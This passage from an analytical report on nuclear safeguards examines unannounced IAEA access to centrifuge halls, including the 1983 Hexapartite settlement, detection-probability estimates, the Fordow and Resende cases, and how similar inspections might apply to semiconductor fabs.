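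The team also considered sending in a camera instead of an inspector. A plant employee would carry it to agreed places in an order set by the inspector, and its internal clock would help the inspector judge whether the time taken to walk between them was plausible. In another version, the equipment would travel on a cart that read coded markers along the route and counted its wheel turns.

Gordon and colleagues rejected both ideas because the plant's staff would control the cameras, measuring equipment and recorders. The staff could misrepresent where the equipment was or which item it was measuring. Rows of centrifuges look much alike, so an inspector watching the recording might not be able to tell that an employee had filmed the wrong row. The team did accept fixed cameras, because the inspector could verify their positions and fields of view.

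The team still considered some measurements by staff in Strategy 5, which relied on sealed instruments that would exchange encrypted signals with location devices. The inspector could then tell which instrument had taken a reading and where. The team kept this option open for collimated gamma detectors, which are shielded to register radiation from one direction only. For readings on a particular centrifuge or pipe, the team had found no feasible way to verify both the location and the correct use of the instrument.

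These rankings were provisional. A small group of Union Carbide employees made the initial assessments of the instruments after talking to experts at the laboratories, and some assessments were based on very limited experiments. The team had not shown that any of the ten strategies would be effective, and it left the question of how often visits would be needed for later study.

The paper was still useful for the negotiation because it showed how much the strategies depended on the building. Six of the ten used features peculiar to Portsmouth, such as its crane bays, and might not work at other plants, so a rule for all six governments could not depend on them. The other four (1, 5, 7 and 10) all put instruments on the cascade floor, and only strategy 5 left the staff in charge of them. On this evidence, a common approach was always likely to involve inspectors on the floor, unless the parties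 accepted much weaker verification.

### The quarrel among the Urenco partners

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop and use centrifuges together. They tried to negotiate as a bloc in the HSP, but for the first year they had great difficulty agreeing on a common position. Some attempts to reconcile the three positions failed completely. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) traces the quarrel through documents released by the American, British and German governments.

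By late 1981, the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal with the IAEA. The Dutch government was threatening to conclude a facility attachment for the Almelo plant on terms its partners opposed.

Such a settlement would have affected Britain and West Germany as well as the Netherlands. The partners shared their technology, so an inspector at Almelo might also learn British and German secrets. Britain and West Germany would also have struggled to explain why inspectors could see something at Almelo but not at Capenhurst or Gronau. The partners knew that secrets could escape because in the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, had taken centrifuge designs from the Urenco programme to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

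Walker's documents on the Dutch threat to settle alone come from three other governments. They are good evidence of what London and Bonn feared, but weaker evidence of what The Hague would have done. The Dutch may have made the threat to hurry their partners.

Walker thinks the partnership did more good than harm, although it arguably slowed the development of safeguards for Almelo because the Dutch could not easily settle without two other governments. Joint ownership itself has some value against proliferation, and he thinks that this, together with the limited access the HSP eventually agreed to, was worth more than a separate Dutch settlement.

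There is a good case for his view. A government that wanted to misuse a jointly owned plant would have to hide the misuse from its partners as well as from inspectors, and an early Dutch agreement might have left Japan and the United States with no common standard to join. But no such agreement was made, so nobody knows what access the Dutch would have granted or whether other governments would have followed.

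### The settlement of February 1983

On 4 February 1983, the participants chose to combine inspection outside the cascade hall with limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA), a small number of visits to the hall each year without advance warning. Menzel reports that they considered this the "best solution" for commercial centrifuge plants in states party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors would check the cylinders and the accounts outside the hall, much as advocates of the closed box had wanted, and look for signs of HEU inside it. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a 1987 conference paper, describes one measure the HSP recommended, a "go/no-go" test of whether the gas in the product pipes is below 20 per cent enrichment. The test gives only a yes or a no, so inspectors can do it without recording a precise enrichment for each cascade.

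The outcome most resembles strategy 7 in the American paper, with fewer visits. Gordon and colleagues had estimated that inspectors with portable instruments would need to enter 12 to 52 times a year. The IAEA now typically makes four to fourteen unannounced visits a year. The gap suggests how much the owners' interest in secrecy affected the outcome, but it does not show that the agreed number is too low, because the American estimate was preliminary.

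According to the Belfer Center's summary, Walker concluded from the archives that the participants resolved the question of cascade access largely through political compromise. That seems right, because an engineer can estimate how much each extra visit improves detection, and perhaps how much an inspector might learn about the machines, but no calculation can determine how much disclosure a government should accept in exchange for better detection.

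### Equal terms for competitors

The participants also agreed that the approach should apply equally to all technology holders. Britain and the United States, which the treaty did not oblige to accept safeguards, made diplomatic commitments to use the approach at their current and future centrifuge plants.

Equal terms mattered because these governments, or companies they owned, competed for the same customers. A power station can use uranium of the right enrichment from any supplier. Inspection costs money because the operator has to provide escorts, cover sensitive equipment and sometimes rearrange work. An inspector might also notice something useful to a rival. If inspectors had entered halls in West Germany and Japan but not in Ohio, the American plant would have avoided the expense and the risk.

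Reciprocity probably also made the American proposals easier to trust. The United States had pressed for access to other countries' centrifuge halls while those countries suspected it of trying to hold back their industries. Once it agreed to admit inspectors at Portsmouth on the same terms, it had its own centrifuge secrets to protect, which gave it a reason not to demand more access than safeguards required. A government that wanted to keep inspectors away from its own machines also had to accept that they would see less of other countries' machines.

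The equality applied only to centrifuge plants, so it did not cover France's diffusion plant, which sold to the same market. It also concerned the method of inspection more than the amount. Under a voluntary offer, the IAEA chooses which plants to inspect, so a British or American operator could face the same rules as a Dutch one and still receive fewer visits, or none.

### Agreement on measures without agreement on purpose

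West Germany and Japan could sign up to LFUA without accepting the American view of undeclared activities, because the same inspection could be interpreted in two ways. Suppose that a plant has declared a maximum of 5 per cent enrichment, and an inspector uses the go/no-go test to confirm that the gas in a product pipe is below 20 per cent. An American official would see this as a check for undeclared production of HEU, while a West German official could say that the inspector had merely checked that the plant was operating within its declaration.

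The ambiguity made agreement possible, but it was easier to maintain for HEU than for unreported LEU. To search for undeclared feed, the IAEA would have had to look openly for uranium that the state had never reported, and its authority to do so was in dispute. The 1983 approach did not close this gap in detecting unreported LEU production. Politics may not be the only reason. As the American paper had noted, a cascade enriching undeclared uranium to an ordinary level behaves like any other, which made detection technically difficult. States moved towards the broader view of safeguards only after inspectors uncovered a secret enrichment programme in Iraq in 1991, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

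The HSP had agreed on an approach, but the IAEA still had to negotiate how to apply it at each plant. The former official in PNNL's transcript remembers taking over those negotiations from a colleague. In the mid-1980s, American and IAEA negotiators were still working out which techniques the facility attachment for Portsmouth would allow, and they did not yet fully trust each other. The US government cancelled the plant in 1985, before commercial production began.

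## Unannounced visits to the centrifuge hall

The 1983 settlement allowed the IAEA to make a few unannounced visits to the cascade hall each year. Their value depends on how long inspectors wait to be let in, what they can recognise inside, and how soon they are likely to return.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines limited frequency unannounced access (LFUA) as applying only to gas centrifuge plants with a declared enrichment of 5 per cent or less, in states whose safeguards agreements follow INFCIRC/153. Together with the checks outside the hall, the visits should allow inspectors to detect in time the diversion of one significant quantity (SQ) of uranium, including uranium that the operator has enriched beyond the declared level. A plant that openly makes uranium enriched to 20 or 60 per cent needs a different approach, because highly enriched gas in its pipes may be what the state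 declared.

### From the request to the door

The IAEA chooses the date of a visit and doesn't need to suspect anything. Under INFCIRC/153, the state normally gets at least a week's notice of a routine inspection at a plant enriching uranium to 5 per cent or below, and 24 hours' notice where the enrichment is higher. The IAEA may also carry out some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling", and LFUA relies on this exception. Where practicable, the IAEA is also supposed to tell the state the general periods in which it foresees inspections. An operator may therefore know that a visit is likely in a particular quarter, but should not know the day.

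A government that issued a new visa for every inspection trip would know about each unannounced visit in advance. States with an Additional Protocol must give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, which removes this source of warning.

According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA typically asks to enter the cascade hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities. Switzerland has no enrichment plant, but its *Safeguards Ordinance* (2021) also requires access within two hours at unannounced inspections of nuclear facilities.

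The operator needs some of this time to find an escort, brief the inspectors on safety and put sensitive items out of sight. Under INFCIRC/153, escorts may not delay or impede inspectors, so an operator cannot lawfully keep them outside just because the usual escort is unavailable.

Working hours can restrict the visits more than the two-hour delay does. Durst and colleagues report that some countries do not permit LFUA in the evening, at weekends or on holidays, depending on their agreements with the IAEA, even though a centrifuge plant keeps running at those times. If inspectors can arrive only during an eight-hour day on 250 working days a year, they have access for 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. This hardly matters if the operator needs weeks to misuse the plant, but during a long public holiday the operator would know that no inspectors were coming for several days.

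### Inside the hall

Inspectors may have to follow a fixed route. The IAEA's guide for designers suggests a route that hides the enrichment technology but lets inspectors see the pipes they need to check. It also recommends keeping the hall uncluttered and putting sampling points where inspectors can reach them.

Inspectors spend most of the visit looking at pipes. In a plant that makes reactor fuel, the cascades run side by side, and each one enriches natural uranium to 5 per cent or less. If the operator joins the product pipe of one cascade to the feed pipe of another, the second cascade starts with uranium that is already enriched. Repeating this can produce HEU, though not very efficiently. Inspectors therefore look for cascades connected in series, new valves, pipes that leave the hall without appearing on the drawings, and equipment for feeding in or withdrawing gas where none should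 be.

To find such changes among hundreds of similar pipes, inspectors compare the hall with reference photographs. These contain sensitive design information, so they normally stay at the plant in a secure container under the joint seal of the IAEA and the national authority. Governments and operators generally do not allow surveillance cameras in the hall, so inspectors have only the photographs and what they can see during the visit.

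Durst and colleagues advise designers to make the comparison easier. Some plants run the header pipes overhead in view, and others put them under the floor beneath removable covers. Labels and colour coding help inspectors follow each pipe. Inspectors also need to walk each hall from end to end to confirm its size, and designers should avoid basements or other concealed spaces next to it.

The inspectors may then measure the enrichment of the gas inside a header pipe without opening it. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector against the pipe can estimate how much of it is present. To get the enrichment, they also need the total amount of uranium. The portable instrument, called a cascade header enrichment monitor, includes a small radioactive source for measuring that total. The source loses strength, so the plant has to replace it about every two or three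 years.

Inspectors must be able to trace the pipe from the detector back to its cascade, because a reading from the wrong pipe is useless. Some plants are harder to check than others because the approved equipment requires a minimum pipe diameter. Uranium that has settled on the inside of a pipe also gives off gamma rays, which can hide the weaker signal from the gas. The limit for the go/no-go test is 20 per cent, so gas enriched to 15 per cent would pass even at a plant with a declared maximum of 5 per cent.

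Inspectors could settle such doubts by taking a sample of the gas for laboratory analysis. The IAEA's internal criteria provide for this, but Durst and colleagues found that states seldom allow it in the cascade hall. Inspectors usually rely on samples taken elsewhere and on wiping surfaces with cloths that can pick up traces of HEU. They may also apply seals to equipment or check existing ones.

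### When something does not match

An inspector who finds an unfamiliar valve cannot open it or stop the cascade. The inspector usually asks the operator to explain it and compares the answer with the design information. The IAEA can also repeat measurements, take more samples and review the plant's records. Many discrepancies probably have an ordinary explanation, such as an unreported repair.

If the state's answers are inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which may include places outside the normal route, but it must consult the state first. In an urgent case, the Board of Governors can call on the state to act without waiting for a dispute to be settled. These steps can take much longer than two hours, and an operator with something to hide may have undone any changes to the plant by the time inspectors obtain wider access. This makes notes and measurements from the first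 visit very important.

### What the yearly number of visits achieves

The usual range is 4 to 14 visits a year, though it is often given as 4 to 12. The *Safeguards Glossary* bases the frequency of visits on the plant's "design and operational features", which could include its size but also how easily an operator can rearrange the pipes. It does not give a scale based on capacity, although people often say that larger plants get more visits. That would make sense, since a larger plant can produce an SQ of HEU faster.

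A simple formula gives an idea of what each number of visits achieves:

P = 1 − (1 − dL/365)^n.

Here n is the number of visits in a year, L is the number of days a change remains visible, and d is the chance that inspectors notice it if they visit during that time. A visit on a random day has an L/365 chance of falling within that period and a dL/365 chance of leading to detection. The chance that inspectors miss the change on all n visits is therefore (1 − dL/365)^n, and P is the chance that they detect it on at least one.

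| Days visible (L) | Chance of noticing (d) | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year | 14 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 15% | 18% |
| 5 | 50% | 3% | 8% | 9% |
| 30 | 100% | 29% | 64% | 70% |
| 30 | 50% | 15% | 40% | 44% |
| 90 | 100% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| 90 | 50% | 41% | 79% | 84% |

The rows for 30 days correspond to the IAEA's goal of detecting HEU production within a month. Even if inspectors never overlook anything, twelve visits a year meet that goal only about two times in three, and four visits less than one time in three. Inspectors would need nine visits a year for an even chance of meeting it and 27 for a 90 per cent chance. The IAEA therefore cannot rely on LFUA alone, and continuous monitors on product pipes are useful where the operator accepts them.

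At a very large plant, the change to the pipes may be visible for less than 30 days. By one estimate, a plant of 4 million SWU a year can make 12 SQ a month, so the first would take two and a half days. If changing the pipes and restoring them adds five days, the change is visible for seven and a half days, and twelve visits have a 22 per cent chance of finding it. Wiping surfaces for particles of HEU may still expose the misuse afterwards, but the uranium would already exist.

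The formula also assumes that each visit date is chosen independently at random. If the IAEA instead visited on one random day in each calendar month, the twelve visits would be spread more evenly, and the chance of catching a 30-day change that starts at a random time would rise from 64 to about 83 per cent. But an operator can choose when to start. After a visit on the first of the month, he would know that inspectors would not return until the next month. Independent random dates avoid this problem, although they sometimes leave long gaps between visits.

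A fixed yearly total creates a similar weakness. If the operator knew that the IAEA would make exactly twelve visits and the twelfth took place in October, he would know that no more were coming until January. The IAEA can prevent this by keeping the total uncertain or holding a visit back until the end of the year. Extra visits cost money and annoy the operator, but the IAEA can leave open the possibility of one at very little cost.

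### What an operator can hide in two hours

If an operator can undo a change before the inspectors enter, the inspectors will never see it. In the formula, d is then zero, so more visits do not help.

Two hours is enough to close a valve, uncouple a flexible hose or wheel a small cylinder out of the hall. It may also be enough to remove the gas from a cascade, because centrifuges hold very little and plants have equipment for emptying them quickly in an emergency. It would take much longer to cut steel pipes, weld them back into their old positions and make them vacuum-tight again, or to clean uranium deposits from inside them.

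An operator who expected inspections would therefore prefer to install extra valves beforehand and switch between arrangements by opening and closing them. So inspectors have to treat an undeclared valve as a problem even when it is shut and the gas beside it is at the right enrichment. Designs that let the operator change the connections easily are useful for making several products, but they make the two-hour delay more dangerous.

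A shorter delay would rule out some of these possibilities, but it would also give the operator less time to protect secrets, and the operator might respond by covering more of the hall permanently. Two hours works as a compromise because most of the worrying changes involve fixed pipes.

### Fordow, January 2023

One well-documented surprise inspection took place at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant that fell outside the strict definition of limited frequency unannounced access (LFUA) because Iran had declared that it was enriching uranium there to up to 60 per cent. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), dated 1 February, first described the inspection, and a report of the same title gave a fuller account on 28 February.

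In November 2022, Iran began feeding uranium enriched to 5 per cent into two linked cascades at Fordow to produce uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Each cascade had 166 IR-6 centrifuges, and one had modified pipework that made it easier to change how the cascade operated. The IAEA told Iran on 25 November that it intended to inspect the plant more often and more intensively, and then did so.

Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023. Later that day, Iran changed the connection between two cascades without telling the IAEA. The inspectors returned unannounced on 21 January and found the cascades connected in a substantially different way from the one Iran had declared. Two days later, the IAEA wrote to Iran that Iran's safeguards agreement required it to declare the change in advance. In a note that the IAEA circulated, Iran described the matter as a technical question about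 how the two cascades were connected.

In a separate inspection on 22 January, the regular monthly verification, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the plant samples its product. The laboratory found particles containing up to 83.7 per cent uranium-235. Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started making 60 per cent enriched uranium in November or while staff were replacing a feed cylinder.

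On 26 February, the IAEA sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the plant's most enriched product since November and found its contents still enriched to no more than 60 per cent. This is good evidence that Iran had not put much 84 per cent uranium into the cylinder, but it does not rule out a brief peak in enrichment. The cylinder held about 19 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, so 100 grams at 84 per cent would have raised the average by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The sample also provided no evidence about material that went elsewhere.

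The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) records that the IAEA later resolved its questions about the particles and installed additional devices at Fordow to monitor enrichment. The IAEA has done almost no safeguards work in Iran since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked the country.

The IAEA's Director General took the events at Fordow as clear evidence that the agency could detect and report changes in good time. That is fair for the pipework, since inspectors found an undeclared connection within five days and the IAEA reported it to its Board eleven days later. But the IAEA had recently increased its inspections at the plant. With twelve random visits a year, the chance of finding such a change within five days would have been about 15 per cent.

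It is harder to judge how well inspectors would do at a commercial plant. The two cascades at Fordow together had 332 centrifuges, and inspectors already had reason to watch them closely. A commercial hall has many more cascades, most of which have not changed recently. The IAEA's reports also do not describe how inspectors recognised the new connection, so the case gives no figure for d.

Iran made the change only hours after a visit, as an operator who expected no inspectors for a while would, but there is no evidence that this was its reason. Iran also left the new arrangement in place until inspectors saw it, so the case does not show whether an operator could restore the old one within two hours. The modified pipework might have made such a quick reversal possible.

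Fordow belongs to the Iranian state, so the government that should have declared the change also controlled the plant. Unlike a government with a Urenco plant, it had no foreign co-owners to deceive. Fordow is therefore better evidence of what inspectors can notice than of how often a commercial operator would try to mislead them.

The time needed for laboratory analysis is a further limit. Iran's reply shows that the IAEA had the results within 29 days of taking the samples, but that is almost the full month allowed for detecting HEU. If the inspectors had arrived halfway through the month, the same analysis would have finished too late to meet the goal.

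### Surprise visits to a fab

Nobody makes such visits to fabs today, so their likely value has to be inferred. Limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) works mainly because pipes stay in place, so inspectors can compare them with old photographs, and an operator cannot easily move them in two hours. In a fab, wafers move between machines all day, so photographs from the last visit would not help inspectors find an extra lot.

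A lot spends about 90 days in an advanced fab, which would give inspectors more time to find an undeclared one. If they always recognised it, they would have a 97 per cent chance of finding it with twelve visits a year. But a fab with 90,000 wafers in progress has about 3,600 full lots. If inspectors could check 180 of them on each visit, their chance of detecting the undeclared lot on a visit while it was there, d, would be 5 per cent, and their overall chance of finding it, P, would fall to about 14 per cent.

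That figure is for one lot. The earlier estimate of a significant quantity of chips was 27 lots, and an inspector needs to find only one of them. If all 27 were in the fab at once, a check of 180 lots would have a 75 per cent chance of including at least one. With twelve visits a year, the chance of finding at least one would be about 91 per cent. Spreading the 27 lots over a year would raise that chance to about 98 per cent, because more visits would take place while some of them were in progress. However, inspectors might find one only late in the year, after other lots had left.

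These results look encouraging, but they depend on inspectors recognizing an undeclared lot when they check one. A sealed pod of wafers looks the same whether or not its lot was declared. Before each visit, the foundry would have to give inspectors a complete list of the lots in progress that it could not alter afterwards. The list would have to include phone chips and other products outside the agreement, because otherwise the foundry could claim that any unlisted pod held exempt products.

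With such a list, inspectors could check far more than 180 lots. Each pod has an identifier that the fab's machines read automatically, and many wafers are also marked with their own. A lot that goes through about a thousand steps in 90 days moves roughly eleven times a day, so scanners at the main junctions of the overhead track might record most of the moving pods within a day. Inspectors could scan the storage racks separately. If this raised d to 90 per cent for a single lot, twelve visits a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and four would give 63 per cent.

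However, the foundry controls the labels, so it could give an undeclared pod the identity of a declared one. It could also put extra wafers into a declared pod that was not full. Inspectors would have to check whether any identity appeared in two places at once, and open some pods to count the wafers and read their marks. They could not determine from these checks whether a declared lot carried the product named on the list, so a foundry could still make a prohibited chip under a false name.

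A two-hour delay would matter much more at a fab than at an enrichment plant, because staff could load 27 pods, each under ten kilograms, onto a few trolleys and take them out of the building. Some of the wafers might spoil, since some steps must follow each other within a limited time, but the foundry could accept that loss. To prevent the removal of pods, inspectors would need the right to watch the exits as soon as they arrived. They could also get a record of every pod's location from the fab's software within minutes of requesting it, before anyone had much time to move the pods. The foundry produces that record, so inspectors would still have to check it against the pods on the floor.

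Inspectors could probably get into the clean area within two hours. Engineers from equipment suppliers work in fabs every day, and visitors can put on the protective clothing in less than half an hour. Sealed pods protect the wafers from most of the dust that people bring with them. Inspectors' instruments could be more trouble, because staff would have to clean them and check what they could record. IAEA inspectors face a similar problem at enrichment plants, where designers set aside a locked room of about four metres by four for the inspectors' equipment. A fab could keep readers in a similar room, once the foundry and the inspectorate had both examined them. The foundry would find it harder to accept what inspectors might see, since they could learn secrets from the machines, the screens and the order in which lots move.

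Limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) would probably be easier to apply to a fab's machines than to its wafers. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine is about the size of a bus, takes months to install and stays in place for years. Inspectors could check the machines against photographs and serial numbers, much as they now check the pipes in a centrifuge hall against photographs. Even if they had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing an undeclared machine on each visit, they would have a 94 per cent chance of finding it in four visits over a year. The visits would not detect extra lots made on declared machines, but they would make it hard for a foundry to hide additional capacity in a building it had opened to inspection.

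## Keeping trade secrets out of inspectors' sight

Inspectors in a cascade hall stand a few metres from machines that their owner has kept secret for decades. Operators protect the machines by controlling where inspectors walk, what they can see, which papers they take away and, to some extent, who the inspectors are. Each of these protections also deprives inspectors of some information.

### Routes, covers and sealed drawings

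The IAEA's guide for plant designers sorts activities in the cascade hall into those the inspector performs, those the inspector may watch and those the operator should conceal. Having inspectors follow a fixed route is the simplest way to keep these activities separate. But the operator then knows which parts of the hall inspectors will not see, and those are the obvious places to hide an undeclared valve or withdrawal point.

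Inspectors can recover some of this loss by examining the building before the secret machines arrive. They may start verifying a plant's design before builders pour the concrete. Design verification takes them beyond the strategic points they visit on routine inspections (IAEA 2014). They can measure rooms with a laser range finder, compare them with the drawings and record every opening in the walls. If they have already confirmed that a wall is solid, they lose less when they can't inspect it later, but they still have to come back because an operator can cut a new opening.

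Covers are more troublesome, and the IAEA accepts curtains and similar screens only where restricting access to the location would not adequately protect the secret. A likely reason is that a cover hides something close to the items the inspector came to check, and he cannot tell whether the equipment behind it has changed since his last visit. Where a cover ends matters more than its size. A panel that hides only the casings of a row of centrifuges conceals little that the inspector needs to see, but one that also hides the small pipes joining the machines to the header conceals the place where somebody could connect an undeclared supply of uranium.

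Where pipes have to run through a closed space, the guide recommends an access panel with a sensor that alerts the IAEA if anyone opens it. The hidden stretch should have no valves and no means of adding or withdrawing gas. Inspectors then don't need to look inside on every visit.

The same guide advises operators to give the IAEA as little commercially sensitive design information as possible, and to identify early any documents that must stay at the plant. These documents are kept on site under the seals of both the IAEA and the state. The IAEA's seal stops the operator from secretly replacing a drawing, and the state's seal stops inspectors from reading it alone. But analysts in Vienna cannot consult the drawing when a measurement looks odd. Someone has to travel to the plant, and any specialist who stays behind must rely on a colleague's description.

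Inspectors never learn some facts, the most useful of which is probably the separative capacity of a single centrifuge. Without it, they have to accept the operator's figure for the plant's capacity or estimate it from past production, which is one of the things they are trying to check.

A state can also ask for a special material balance area. A material balance area is a part of a plant with its own account of the uranium that enters, leaves and remains. The special kind surrounds a single secret process step, and inspectors stay outside it. As with the larger closed box of the 1970s, undeclared uranium can enter and leave through an opening the inspectors don't know about. This arrangement would suit a cascade hall much less well than a workshop where technicians take apart failed centrifuges and recover the uranium inside.

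### Rules for the inspectors themselves

Safeguards agreements also restrict what inspectors may do with the information they see. INFCIRC/153 obliges the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass on what it learns under a safeguards agreement, except for limited reporting to its Board and to staff who need the information. Its Statute also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work.

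These rules keep more information from outsiders than from inspectors. Other governments usually receive the IAEA's conclusions without the drawings and measurements behind them, so they have to trust its judgement. Confidentiality may be one reason the agency did not publish how its inspectors recognised the altered pipework at Fordow.

The IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (2005) applies to Austria and twelve other Euratom states, and covers the plants at Almelo and Gronau. Article 7 lets a state name in advance the places where it may ask for managed access, but it puts credible assurance that there is no undeclared material or activity ahead of secrecy. If a screen makes that assurance impossible, the state has to offer an alternative.

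States can refuse individual inspectors without giving a reason. Under the Euratom protocol, the European Atomic Energy Community decides for all the states covered and has three months to reject a newly approved inspector. Not replying counts as acceptance, and the IAEA reports that most states accept inspectors this way. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

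The right to reject individual inspectors lets a technology holder keep out anyone it suspects of working for a rival, but it also lets a government keep out people who know what to look for. In September 2023, eight months after inspectors found the undeclared connection at Fordow, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The Director General said they made up about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for Iran and included enrichment experts. Iran's agreement with the IAEA allowed it to reject them, so the agency could only protest and send others.

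### The screens at Resende

Brazil tested how much of a centrifuge hall a state could hide from inspectors. In 2000 the state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) hired the Brazilian navy to build an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges the navy had designed. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, the design's special feature is that it has two magnetic bearings where others have one. The Arms Control Association reports that Brazil claimed its equipment was up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier technology, and that competitors could learn its secrets by looking at the machines.

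When IAEA inspectors came in early 2004, they found parts of the plant hidden behind walls and coverings. Brazil offered to let them test the uranium entering and leaving the plant and take measurements in the surrounding area. The IAEA also wanted to see the centrifuges to confirm that nobody was diverting material. In April, Agência Brasil reported that Brazil's Ministry of Science and Technology denied obstructing the inspectors.

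According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil objected partly because it reportedly feared that two hours' notice of an unannounced visit would not leave enough time to cover the sensitive parts. It therefore wanted covers that stayed in place.

A second inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), was already involved. It inspects both countries alongside the IAEA under a four-party safeguards agreement, the *Acordo Quadripartite*, which requires inspectors to avoid hampering the two countries' economic and technological development. ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* shows that the agency and Brazil had agreed on an approach for Resende in September 2003, before the public quarrel. In February 2004 a group of experts on sensitive plants recommended extra measures, which Brazil accepted. Negotiations with the IAEA resumed in Vienna that September,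 when Brazil proposed a procedure intended mainly for unannounced inspections.

On 19 October, three IAEA experts went to Resende to check whether the proposed restrictions would impede their work. According to INB's account, published by Brazzil, they saw sampling points, connections and pipes, while the centrifuges stayed behind panels. The day before, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission had announced that the IAEA no longer sought "total and unrestricted access", according to the Arms Control Association.

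In November, the IAEA and ABACC tested a method that uses photographs to check the layout of the first cascade without seeing the centrifuges. ABACC reports that both inspectorates approved the method and completed a satisfactory first verification of the cascade's design. The method's reliability would depend on who took the photographs. The American team that studied the Portsmouth plant in 1981 rejected cameras carried by staff because an employee could film the wrong row of machines.

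Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, announced an agreement in principle on 25 November. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) quotes him as saying it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercially sensitive information. Squassoni and Fite give the apparent terms. Brazil could screen the bearings in the first module of four cascades, but it had to redesign the casings for later modules, presumably so that the casings would hide the bearings. The IAEA would add seals or surveillance where uranium entered and left the cascades.

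The Brazilian writers Primo, Barros and García Rodríguez conclude in *Techno-Scientific Sovereignty and Echoes of the Cold War* (2025) that Brazil won more than this, restricting inspections to the plant's inputs and outputs. That doesn't fit well with ABACC's account, in which inspectors verified the design of a whole cascade, seeing the pipework but not the centrifuges. ABACC took part in the negotiations and reported on them at the time, so its version is probably closer to what happened.

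### Was Resende a bad precedent?

The sharpest criticism came in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), which *Science* published three days after the October visit. It warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran and any other treaty member that built an enrichment plant. It also argued that inspectors could not be sure what was connected to centrifuges behind a screen, so Brazil could feed the centrifuges from a hidden supply and stockpile the product while inspectors underestimated the plant's efficiency.

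INB hoped to reach 100,000 SWU a year at Resende, according to Primo and colleagues. A plant of that size would need roughly six weeks to perform the 11,500 SWU required for an extra significant quantity in LEU, which a large commercial plant performs in hours. Inspectors who knew Resende's true capacity would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the gap in its declared output. But if the machines were 30 per cent better than inspectors believed, the plant would have 30,000 SWU a year to spare, enough for about two and a half significant quantities in LEU. In that case, keeping the machines' performance secret would help a cheat more than the screen itself would.

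The operator would still need undeclared uranium (about five large feed cylinders in this example) and pipes to carry the gas. The extra surveillance at feed and withdrawal points therefore made sense. But it would not detect a separate pipe that ran behind the panels and out through the floor, so inspectors also had to know where the panels ended and what passed beneath them.

The warning about precedent was partly right. The article pointed out that the IAEA had already let the Brazilian navy shield centrifuges at a pilot plant for several years, which made it harder to refuse at Resende. Resende's effect as a precedent abroad is less clear. Iran's main disputes with the IAEA have concerned undeclared sites, late design information and the removal of monitoring equipment, and there is little sign that Iran used Resende to justify screens. The requirement to redesign later casings also made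 the concession narrower than critics had feared.

Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) argue in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that other countries will resist full access, since Brazil did so even though it had given up its weapons programme and was cooperating with other governments. Brazil had also declined to sign an Additional Protocol (Carnegie Endowment, 2014), so the IAEA could not rely on the protocol's clause that puts credible assurance above managed access.

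The arrangement has lasted. Brazil inaugurated the plant in 2006, and ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that the two inspectorates successfully carried out unannounced and short-notice random inspections in Brazil and Argentina in 2024. ABACC also reports that the navy's technology centre and INB supplied speakers for a course, held partly at Resende, that trained six inspectors from each agency. This is good evidence that inspectors can do their job there to their own satisfaction, but nobody outside the two agencies can test whether they would detect a hidden connection.

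### Operators who may not open their own machines

At some plants, the operator knows little more about the inside of the centrifuges than the inspectors do. Under an arrangement the industry calls "black box" supply, a technology holder makes and installs the machines, and a contract or treaty forbids the operator to open them or study their design.

Under a 2005 treaty between France and the three Urenco governments, the staff of Orano's plant at Tricastin have no access to the design of its centrifuges, which are supplied by a joint venture called the Enrichment Technology Company. Urenco's plant in New Mexico received its machines on similar terms, as did the centrifuge plants Russia built in China in the 1990s. The IAEA has inspected one of the Chinese plants, at Hanzhong.

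Operators of black-box centrifuges run their plants, keep uranium accounts and fill orders without knowing how the rotor works. They weigh cylinders, measure enrichment and monitor pipe pressures, all from outside the centrifuge. An inspector checking the same accounts does not need to know how the rotor works either.

This supports Brazil's claim that inspectors could work without seeing the bearings, but it doesn't support hiding the hall. A black-box operator still sees every casing, pipe and valve, and knows what capacity the supplier promised. Someone could also make HEU by rearranging the pipes between unopened machines. The practice shows that the inside of the centrifuge can stay secret without weakening inspections much, as long as inspectors can see everything connected to it.

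### How centrifuge secrets have actually escaped

The theft that technology holders remember best, Khan's from the Urenco programme, was committed by a contractor's employee and did not involve inspectors. Khan, a metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, in 1972. In autumn 1974 he spent about sixteen days at Almelo translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He left for Pakistan in December 1975, knowing two centrifuge designs and which companies supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Squassoni and Fite recount that he later admitted supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea.

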